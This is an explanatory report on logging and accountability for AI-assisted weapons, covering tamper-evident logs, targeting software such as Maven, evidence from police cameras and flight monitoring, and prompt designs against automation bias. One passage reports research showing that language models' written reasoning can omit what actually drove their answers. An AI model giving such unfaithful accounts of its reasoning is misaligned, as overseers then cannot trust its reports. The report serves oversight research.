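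Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using hashes to prove that a human had ordered an attack by a remotely operated weapon. Their paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, was a working paper for a group of scientists who wanted to ban autonomous weapons. Each state would keep its own recordings. A "glass box", a device with a published design, would store only the hash of each recording and the time of the command to fire. Inspectors would collect the hashes and could learn nothing about the attack from them, but they could later ask for the recording and check that it matched.

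The console would also send the hash to a second glass box on the weapon. Finding the hash there would show that the console and weapon were in contact, and the command's timestamp would have to be earlier than the shot's. This suits a weapon that fires only on command. The farm-truck munition needed no such command, so its log has to show instead that the operator could have stopped it, which is why entry 7 includes a link check.

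*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents, recommends arranging hashes in a tree. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats until one code remains. An army could then prove that a single entry is genuine without revealing the rest of the log. The proof would need only about 15 codes for a log of 18,000 entries.

The same survey recommends that agents sign every action with a secret key, so that nobody can later disown it. With human operators, a signature shows only that someone used operator K3's key, which a colleague may have borrowed. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove who gave a command. They suggest physical keys for which the operator and commander are personally accountable, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.

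An intact chain also cannot reveal events that the system never recorded, such as the prompt appearing. If an enemy fed the munition false satellite positions, the chain will preserve them. Someone could also switch off the recorder or lose the entire log. Regular entries at least make gaps visible, since a half-minute gap in a log with ten entries a second means 300 missing entries. But investigators may not be able to tell whether a fault or a person caused the gap.

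### Storage and survival

Storing the data is cheap. Over 30 minutes, ten records a second of 1 kB each make

10 × 1 kB × 1,800 = 18,000 kB = 18 MB.

Thirty minutes (1,800 seconds) of video at 5 Mbit/s takes 9,000 Mbit, or about 1.1 GB. Recording both the camera's view and the operator's screen would double that, which would still fit easily on an ordinary memory card.

Recording less often would save space but might lose the evidence that matters. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a slow robot might save a camera image every ten seconds or less often. At that rate, the operator's 40 seconds would leave about four images, and the one that the software labelled might not be among them. A weapon should therefore save the image behind every target proposal, whatever its normal schedule.

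Making the data survive is harder. A flight recorder needs armour only for rare accidents, but a loitering munition destroys itself whenever it works as intended. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests that such weapons send their data to the control station before they strike, though he says the rules for these weapons still need to be devised. For the last 40 seconds before the dive, the munition would have to send 400 kB of records and 25 MB of video.

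Jamming can prevent a munition from sending all its data in time. Suppose it slows the link to 100 kbit/s. The records, which need only 80 kbit/s, would still get through, but the video would take more than half an hour to send. The munition should therefore send the records first, and then the image used to label the target.

If the link fails completely, a drone that returns can deliver its log later, as a fictional rescue drone does in *Law at the Speed of AI* after losing contact in the mountains. A munition that hits its target can't deliver its log, but the console would still hold the orders, settings and model version from before launch. An investigator could use these to judge the decision to launch, but might never learn what the munition's camera captured at the end.

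Wreckage can sometimes supply missing records. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) notes that analysts may be able to recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones. But armed forces may encrypt the data or fit a self-destruct device to keep secrets from the enemy, which also keeps evidence from investigators. A munition that exploded on a farm truck is also less likely to leave a readable log than one that crashed in a field.

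### Swarms

A swarm of 100 munitions would produce 1.8 GB of records and about 110 GB of video in half an hour. Storing this much data is manageable, but establishing the order of events is harder because each munition keeps its own log by its own clock. Suppose munition A detects a vehicle and sends the location to munition B, which strikes it. If B copies the hash of A's message into its own log, investigators can prove that the message came before B's next entry, even if the two clocks disagree. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, similarly requires a record of which decisions depended on earlier ones.

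Someone must also be responsible for combining the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering each member of a swarm under the system that directs it, so that investigators could trace a strike to a commander after the munition is gone.

Recording what was on the operator's screen is even more important with a swarm, because nobody can watch 100 camera feeds at once. The log might show that the proposal from munition 63 was on the screen for two seconds, or that it never appeared. If it never appeared, it would make little sense to blame the operator for failing to check it, though the commander who assigned 100 munitions to one person might bear more of the responsibility.

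### Models whose outputs nobody can explain

Some software follows rules that people wrote, such as "Do not strike if a person is within 50 metres", and a log can record which rule applied. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that a recording of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would show investigators exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for written rules. But software that recognises vehicles in images has usually learned to do so from examples, and its internal states are huge quantities of numbers with no obvious meaning. A log could contain all of them without showing why the farm truck scored 0.81.

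Investigators can still experiment by running model 17 on image 8841 again, then painting out the ladder on the truck's roof and checking whether the score changes. If it drops to 0.2, the ladder probably contributed to the mistake. They need an exact copy of the model and the exact image it received, because even compressing the image can change the score. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, its makers have to save a new copy of the model after every update. A hash can confirm that investigators have the right copy, but they can't use it to recreate a lost one.

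The *Singapore Consensus* also recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Language models can write out their reasoning in plain words, but Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that this written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model's answer. In one of their experiments, the correct option in every worked example was "A". This made the models more likely to choose "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned this pattern. Written reasoning in a log is therefore good evidence of what the operator read, but weaker evidence of why the software recommended the target.

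### What deployed systems record

Altmann says that armed forces already routinely record attacks by remotely controlled weapons, and he concludes that adding hashes would cost very little. He does not describe what the recordings contain, and outsiders generally cannot check because the armed forces keep them.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is unusually well documented for a targeting decision-support system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes how people use it. AI models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same program. The version used by the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so a useful log would have to identify which sources were used for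 each target. It would also have to identify the language model, since the model can change. Maven has used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon decided in 2026 to replace.

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Many people were working at once, so each may have had much longer per target, but only detailed records could show how long anyone spent on a particular one.

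The American company Palantir, which builds Maven, advertises several relevant features of its targeting software in the brochure *Target Workbench* (2023). Armed forces can require approvals before anyone acts on a sensitive target. The software lists the changes that people make to each target and records decisions for later evaluation. It can also warn users that intelligence is getting old and display sites from a no-strike list. Palantir does not say in the brochure whether the software records which warnings were on a user's screen, or how long the user looked at them before approving a strike. If the software does not record these, investigators would lack the equivalent of entries 4 and 5 in the farm-truck log.

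*Audit logs*, part of Palantir's documentation, gives more detail about Foundry, the company's general-purpose data platform. Foundry records who did what, when and to which data, and new entries become available within about 15 minutes. It also records which data it loaded for a user. This is close to a record of what the screen showed, but a user may load a report and never scroll down to the warning on its second page.

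Palantir acknowledges in its documentation that someone can fake the field that identifies the machine behind a request. When a customer exports its organisation's logs, the export typically omits actions taken solely by automated accounts, because these accounts do not belong to an organisation. In a targeting system, the missing entries might include the software's own proposals. A customer can also set the exported copy to delete entries after up to 730 days, which may be too short if civilians' deaths come to light years later.

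Outsiders cannot check whether Maven keeps the same records. CSIS quotes an unpublished Palantir document that describes Maven as "powered by the Palantir Platform". Even if the platform offers the same logs, outsiders cannot tell which ones the Pentagon has switched on, how long it keeps them or whether it protects them against tampering.

Newer systems spread the evidence over more devices. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that, according to Palantir representatives, customers can automate a strike so far that a person only has to approve the target before the software passes it to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. To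 reconstruct a strike that combined the two, an investigator would need the logs from both the soldier's device and the aircraft, including what each screen showed.

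## Does being recorded make people more careful?

A complete log would help investigators understand the strike on the farm truck, but the operator might have dismissed the prompt just as quickly even knowing that the console was recording. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing recorded and unrecorded weapon crews. The closest evidence comes from laboratory experiments with automated aids, police officers who wear cameras, and airlines that analyse their flight data.

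### Having to explain oneself

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction, and the students could check it against other instruments. The experimenters told some students they would have to justify their overall performance, and told others they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, their response speed or how well they tracked a moving target. The rest would not have to justify anything.

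Students who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite contrary evidence. Holding students accountable for speed or tracking did not have this effect. An army that reviews its logs mainly for reaction times might therefore make its crews faster without making them check more often.

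The experiment closest to weapon use is reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017). In it, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable. This suggests that accountability could help operators avoid errors when a weapon's software performs worse in the field than in tests. But the sample was small, and the students had no training as soldiers and were in no danger.

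Professionals may react differently. *Automation bias*, a 1998 simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable. Airline pilots already work under constant scrutiny, so one more demand for an explanation may have had little effect. The same could be true of a well-trained missile crew.

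Operators can be logged without an authority figure present. To test accountability under that condition, Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared significantly different amounts with the partner and earned different scores, so the prospect of an interview can change behaviour even when nobody is watching. However, they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. An air-defence crew may sit at the same console for months, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, because most of the experiments are short.

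In a review of research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability improves thinking most when people learn before deciding that they will be held accountable, and do not know what their audience wants to hear. A crew that knows its commander likes quick strikes may prepare a defence of its speed instead of examining the vehicle more carefully.

### Cameras on police officers

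Trials of police body cameras provide evidence from real work with real consequences. The cameras looked very effective in an early trial in Rialto, California, reported in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. Ariel, Farrar (Rialto's police chief) and Sutherland randomly assigned 988 shifts over a year to take place with or without cameras. Officers used force 8 times during the 489 shifts with cameras and 17 times during the 499 without.

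These numbers are small. In the main analysis, the rate of force without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78, so there may have been no difference. The difference was statistically significant in a second analysis that accounted for the number of encounters with the public.

The better-known result is that complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. But two of those three came from shifts with cameras, so the randomised comparison does not show that cameras reduced complaints. The researchers suggest that because the same 54 officers worked both kinds of shift, they may have carried better habits from shifts with cameras to those without. Something else may also have changed in Rialto that year.

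The largest trial took place in Washington, DC. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly gave cameras to 1,189 officers, left 1,035 without, and tracked both groups for at least seven months. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the standard error was 87, so they could not distinguish this from no effect. They found no significant change in complaints either.

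Officers assigned a camera did use it, uploading about 665 videos a year on average, compared with 14 for officers not assigned one. About a third of calls brought officers from both groups to the same scene, so the cameras could have improved both groups' behavior and hidden an effect. But use of force and complaints against officers didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have made officers careful, so the researchers looked separately at force used at night, when fewer people are filming, and found no effect then either.

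*Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 30 studies. Complaints against officers fell by 16.6%, though it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people became less willing to complain. Police use of force fell by 6.8%, with a confidence interval from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Based on this review, CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, rates cameras as ineffective at reducing force. That rating is a little too strong, since the data are also compatible with a reduction of almost a fifth.

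Some of the variation may depend on who controls the recording. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, found no average effect on force across ten trials. But compared with shifts without cameras, officers used force 37% less where they followed instructions to record every encounter, and 71% more where they chose when to record. The paper recommends switching the camera on early and telling suspects about it.

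However, nobody randomly assigned officers to follow or ignore the instructions, and an officer may switch on a camera because an encounter is already turning violent. The officers in Washington recorded nearly everything they should have, but their use of force did not fall. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras work better when officers have little discretion, but they call for more research.

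A weapon's log starts automatically, which removes most of this discretion unless the crew can switch it off. But the police results may overstate what a log can do, because a suspect who sees a camera may calm down, making force less necessary, while the driver of a farm truck will not know that a munition has a log.

Operators may also have more room to improve than police officers, who can see the people they hurt. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they do. Operators may feel that the computer is in charge or that the rest of the crew shares the responsibility. Recording the name of the person who made each decision could counter this, though Cummings did not test the idea.

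### Someone has to look

Most police footage goes unwatched. The officers with cameras in the Washington trial would have recorded about 790,000 videos a year, at 665 each. The average video lasted more than 11 minutes, so watching them all would take about 145,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 80 people. As *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* argues, officers have little reason to change their conduct if they do not believe anyone will review the footage.

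Researchers have begun to test this by having software review the footage. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomised trials in two large American police agencies. Among officers whose footage the software reviewed, substandard conduct became significantly less common in one agency, and highly professional conduct became more common in the other. A six-month trial in two smaller Arizona departments had weaker results. Reviewed officers earned more high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, but whether the combined result for both was significant depended on how the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

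These trials are better evidence for reviewing recordings than for making them, because officers in both groups already wore cameras. The software also helped to define good conduct in these trials, which is a weakness because officers can learn to stop swearing near a microphone without learning better judgement. Similarly, a weapon operator can open a second image without looking at it.

It may also matter whether people expect someone to act on a bad review. The agency where substandard conduct fell was under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, so its officers had particular reason to expect this. The other agency had no such oversight, but the two could also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

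The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* describes what seems to be an early version of one of these results. Profanity, insults, threats and similar language fell by 57% among 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado. The city had let its $250,000 contract for the AI review software expire before the results came out.

Fear of consequences may not explain any of this. The British College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras* (2021) notes that the studies it covers could not be used to test whether behaviour changed because people knew they were being watched. But it mentions one study in which officers complied best with the rules on using cameras when a senior officer was present.

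Reviewing weapon logs should be easier than reviewing police video, because software can flag hasty dismissals without interpreting a conversation. A person who understands the situation must still decide whether each dismissal was reasonable.

### Flight data without blame

Airlines have routinely reviewed recordings for longer, and they mostly promise not to punish pilots for what they find. After a flight, software compares the recorded data with preset limits, such as a maximum speed at a certain height before landing. If the crew exceeded a limit, an analyst examines the event. In many programmes only a "gatekeeper", often a representative of the pilots' union, can find out who was flying and ask them what happened. If many crews descend too steeply at the same airport, the airline can change its training or ask for a different approach route.

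International rules have required airlines to run such programmes for large aircraft since 2005, and the programmes must be non-punitive. Under a 2001 American rule, the Federal Aviation Administration will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

Flying became much safer during the decades in which airlines adopted this monitoring, but engines, cockpit warnings and training also improved, so it is hard to say how much the monitoring contributed. In 2014, Greer Gosnell, John List and Robert Metcalfe measured pilots' response to monitoring more directly, in a fuel-use experiment with 335 Virgin Atlantic captains. The captains flew more efficiently after learning that the airline was monitoring their fuel use, even if they received no further feedback. Captains randomly assigned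 personal targets improved further, though they stood to earn nothing by doing so.

The captains could easily tell what counted as success, as they can when software checks their speed before landing. An army often cannot tell whether a strike hit the right target, especially if nobody visits the site. Patterns are also easy to find in flight data because aircraft land on the same runways thousands of times. They are harder to find in war because an enemy changes its behaviour and the farm machinery differs from one battlefield to the next. Flight-data monitoring is therefore a better model for reviewing whether crews follow procedures than whether they chose the right targets.

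### What scrutiny can cost

Some police researchers worry that cameras could make officers too self-conscious to take control of a dangerous situation. A review by Lum and colleagues found that officers with cameras faced 15.9% more assaults and resistance, but the confidence interval ran from a 4.9% decrease to a 41.3% increase. Another common fear is that officers will avoid trouble by doing less. The review found no sign of this. Work that officers started on their own initiative rose by 3.8%, which was not statistically significant.

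For weapon crews, the effect of hesitation depends on the weapon's design. If a weapon fires only on command, a hesitant operator may let a real rocket launcher escape and kill people. If it fires unless someone stops it, hesitation lets the strike go ahead. Cummings notes that operators of the American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. An operator afraid of making the wrong choice could have hesitated for all ten seconds.

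The way an army reviews logs can also push crews toward one kind of mistake. If it investigates only wrongful strikes, operators can best protect themselves by cancelling any doubtful attack, including those on real launchers. Investigating only escaped targets would instead encourage them to let the munition dive. Reviewing a random sample of both strikes and cancelled strikes would reduce this bias, though it would take more work.

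People who fear blame also keep quiet about mistakes. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with more open leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports of safety problems in the year before a 2001 law gave those who filed reports protection from punishment, and more than 900 in the year after. Automatic logs cannot fully replace such reports, because a near miss may look like an ordinary flight in the log unless the operator explains what almost went wrong.

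### Punishment or learning?

Safety specialists who favour protected review argue that careless acts usually have causes that punishment does not remove. The operator of the farm-truck munition dismissed the prompt in 1.1 seconds. Perhaps the same prompt had appeared 50 times that week over vehicles that were obviously launchers, and everyone in the unit had learned to dismiss it. Disciplining this operator would leave the next one with the same useless prompts. The army needs to hear about the prompts, and the operator is more likely to speak openly if doing so will not lead to a court martial.

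The case for punishment is stronger for weapons than for aircraft. A pilot who lands carelessly may die in the crash, so pilots have a strong reason to be careful whatever the airline does with its data. The operator of a loitering munition may be many kilometres from the people it kills. Müller and Simpson warned about the temptation to shift risk onto foreign civilians, and a confidential review could let an army excuse itself for doing so. Relatives of the dead would have good reason to object if an army used their case only to improve its training.

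Aviation's usual compromise, called "just culture", protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who act deliberately or with gross negligence. European rules adopted in 2014, for example, withdraw protection from people who seriously disregard an obvious risk. Most ordinary negligence remains protected, including some of the carelessness that Müller and Simpson want the law of war crimes to cover. Copying the aviation rules would mean giving up part of their proposal.

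Armies could instead separate safety reviews from disciplinary investigations, as the American armed forces already do after many aircraft accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate investigation gathers its own evidence for discipline and legal claims. For weapon logs, this would mean a protected review of routine use and a legal investigation whenever a strike may have killed civilians unlawfully. Both would need the same log, so the protection would have to cover what operators say about their decisions, but not the automatic entries.

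Nobody has tested whether frequent reviews with modest consequences make weapon crews more careful than rare prosecutions alone, but the police and airline results give some reason to favour the reviews. Reviewers could catch an operator who keeps dismissing prompts before a munition hits a farm truck. The operator could get a call the next day, then retraining, and lose the post if nothing changes.

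## Do prompts and recommendations improve an operator's decisions?

A prompt appears while an operator still has time to look again, whereas reviewers who read a log can retrain the operator only after a skipped check. But the farm-truck operator dismissed a prompt in 1.1 seconds, so a prompt does little good unless its design makes the operator think.

### The main designs

| Design | Possible use before the farm-truck strike | Mistake it could prevent |
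|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The crew confirms a list of steps before launch, such as looking for farms on the map | Forgetting a routine step |
| Tested-conditions warning | The screen warns that nobody has tested the software over farmland | Trusting a label where the software is unreliable |
| Required second view | The attack waits until the operator opens the infrared image | Relying on one sensor |
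| Enforced pause | The approval button stays inactive for ten seconds | Approving by reflex |
| Written reason | The operator types why the vehicle looks like a launcher | Approving without evidence |
| Second approval | Another person views the images and must agree | Acting on one person's error |

Most of these designs work only if the weapon waits for the operator to respond before attacking. The farm-truck munition attacked unless someone stopped it, so the strike would go ahead even if its operator ignored every prompt.

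Software can detect untested conditions by comparing measurements such as visibility and altitude with the ranges that testers covered, or by calculating how much a camera image differs from its training images. The software's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck. In fog, the robot may be mistaking every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard wheels.

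A second approval helps most if the two people judge separately. Suppose each notices 80% of wrong labels. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second person sees the first approval and agrees with it, the pair misses 20%. The software should therefore hide the first answer until the second person has given theirs. Even then, both may make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading image.

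### Arkin's responsibility advisor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks software can help to close Sparrow's responsibility gap by making people accept responsibility explicitly. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a prototype "responsibility advisor" that does this in five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters their name, military ID number and latest training date. A server checks whether they may run the mission.
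2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. They can read its history and rehearse it in simulation.
3. The advisor displays the mission's "obligations", which are the conditions under which the robot must use lethal force. The operator confirms each one separately and sees related cases from the news, with the laws of war that applied to them.
4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator confirms these too.
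5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the rules to an "ethical governor", a program that lets the robot fire only if the mission requires the attack and no rule forbids it. Each rule has a logical form for the software and plain-text descriptions for the operator (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*). If someone translates a rule badly, the operator may approve a description that does not match what the robot will do. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan therefore also assign responsibility to the people who write and translate the rules.

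An operator who wants to fire against the governor's decision must read and tick off every rule that the attack would break. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must then send a separate coded authorisation. The system logs the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. If the attack would still break a rule, the system warns the operator once more and requires a second pull of the trigger. Arkin and colleagues expect the automatic notice to make operators think harder, but they suggest it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override. A single person can stop the robot from firing at any time, without giving a reason.

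The published override logic has a weakness because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. If the governor then detects a civilian and withdraws its permission while the override is still on, the override turns "do not fire" into "fire". The two-person rule might block this, but separate commands for allowing and forbidding an attack would be safer.

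Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the advisor displayed the right rules. An experimenter played a new user in two scenarios based on real events. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the advisor correctly showed that the mission required attacks on such fighters but that the rules prohibited attacks near cultural property. In the other, taken from a video, a helicopter pilot received an order to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners. The researchers still planned to compare operators who had the advisor with operators who did not. A careless operator could click through every screen and type their name to accept responsibility without understanding the rules.

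### Devitt's advance control directive

Devitt proposes that the commander help write an advance control directive, which states what an autonomous system may do while nobody can supervise it properly, perhaps because it acts too fast, its patrol lasts for weeks or there are too many systems to watch. Devitt adapted the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

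The commander first works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down a fast system so they can examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so they stay alert. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the resulting document. The entries on the right are invented.

| Content | Possible entry for the farm-truck munition |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Sometimes mistakes farm machinery for launchers |
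| Operating conditions | Open desert in clear daylight |
| Authorised missions | Attack rocket launchers in area B until 10:15 |
| Legal obligations | Cancel if the target appears to be civilian |
| Commander's goals and risk preferences | Let a launcher escape if only one sensor has identified it |
| Lines of responsibility | Commander C1 answers for the settings, the manufacturer for built-in functions |
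| Safety procedures | Dive into empty ground if the link fails |
| Damaged systems | Mark the crash site and recover the wreck |
| Records | Save every target image and the reason for each decision |

A commander who filled in the second row would have to notice that area B contained farms. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the system in detail. More senior commanders can work from a summary, but Devitt proposes that they accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

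Devitt acknowledges that the medical directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and even a long conversation cannot cover every possibility. Machines may be easier to plan for because engineers can restrict what they do, and Devitt notes that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But an enemy may change its behaviour in ways the directive does not cover.

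Devitt expects armies to build a library of documents that they can update for later missions. This would save work, but a busy commander might sign last month's directive without rereading it. Devitt presents the directive as a concept and reports no trial of it.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested for automation bias in a task based on a version of the American Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator might have to choose among up to 128 missiles.

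In one experiment, 64 engineering students used a printed table of missiles and targets to pick the best missile for a new target. Each student did this once with and once without symbols showing how a computer ranked the three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because it did not account for a piece of intelligence that the students had.

The ranking made the students significantly faster but no more accurate overall. Those who saw a wrong recommendation made significantly more errors than those who saw a correct one. Their task may also have been harder, since they had to consider the extra intelligence, and the researchers do not claim to have proved that the advice caused the errors. Still, the result led them to drop the ranking from their next prototype. The software would still remove missiles that could not reach the target, and the controller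 would choose among the rest unaided.

Cummings and Guerlain also discuss a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended displays that describe the aircraft's condition over ones that recommend actions, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

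*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment on who is most likely to defer to AI. In it, 9,000 people in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

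People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people trust AI more, while greater familiarity makes them trust it less. These rates measure reliance on AI, not error, because they include sensible changes after correct advice.

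In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the American military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). On the easier images, the cadets followed AI advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

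The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Showing trained operators how thoroughly the software has been tested may therefore help them decide when to trust it. Military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they also took the survey three years after the civilians, when people had more experience of AI.

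Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch. The 702 civilians each completed five easier rounds, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 1,560 advised rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 trials, roughly the same number.

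The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An operator may likewise accept a label if rejecting it means filling in a long form. Designers could make rejecting a target at least as easy as approving it.

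Volunteers in experiments may be more careless than professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work than among paid online volunteers judging matters they knew little about. A trained crew may therefore resist bad advice better than most experiments suggest, at least in conditions it knows.

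### Making people think first

An explanation can help people judge a recommendation, but they can also take a fluent explanation as a sign that the software is right. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "Long tubes visible on the vehicle's roof" might help an operator if the screen also enlarges the roof, so they can see at once whether the tubes are a ladder.

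Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. The designs made people decide before they saw the recommendation, made them wait for it, or showed it only when they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to dislike the ones that helped them most. The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought, so the operators most likely to accept a recommendation without thinking may gain the least.

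Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also mentions an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations.

The wording of the question can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging the AI's draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. But participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, and doing both exercises seemed to bring no further benefit.

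Designers should therefore measure how a prompt affects operators' decisions before they rely on operators' opinions of it. Adding more questions may not help. Participants in the experiment wrote at a desk, so the effects could differ for a crew with 40 seconds to stop a strike.

A targeting decision-support system could ask the operator to classify a vehicle before showing the software's label, and require a second look if the two differ. This is harder with the farm-truck munition because the operator sees a vehicle only after the software has selected it, so being shown the picture already reveals how the software classified it. Designers could mix in pictures of vehicles that the software had rejected, but only if the operator had time to look at them.

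### Lessons from surgical checklists

The evidence on checklists is better for surgical teams than for any weapon crew. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on the use of a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. The teams paused at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

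In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result from 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the government had pushed for surgical checklists. They compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

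The eight hospitals had volunteered for the study, and researchers helped them introduce the checklist. Some had few safety routines beforehand, which left more room for improvement. The study compared results before and after the change, without randomly assigning the checklist, so something else may have improved care at the same time. Ontario had fewer deaths to prevent, and many of its hospitals introduced the checklist with little training. The Ontario results were compatible with odds of death up to 20% lower, so they don't rule out a useful benefit.

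Staff may also have ticked the boxes without making the checks. Hospitals in Ontario reported very high compliance, but nobody watched most of the operations. In a 2012 study at an American children's hospital, Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations whose records showed full compliance with the checks required before the first incision. No operation included all 13 checks, and the average was 4.

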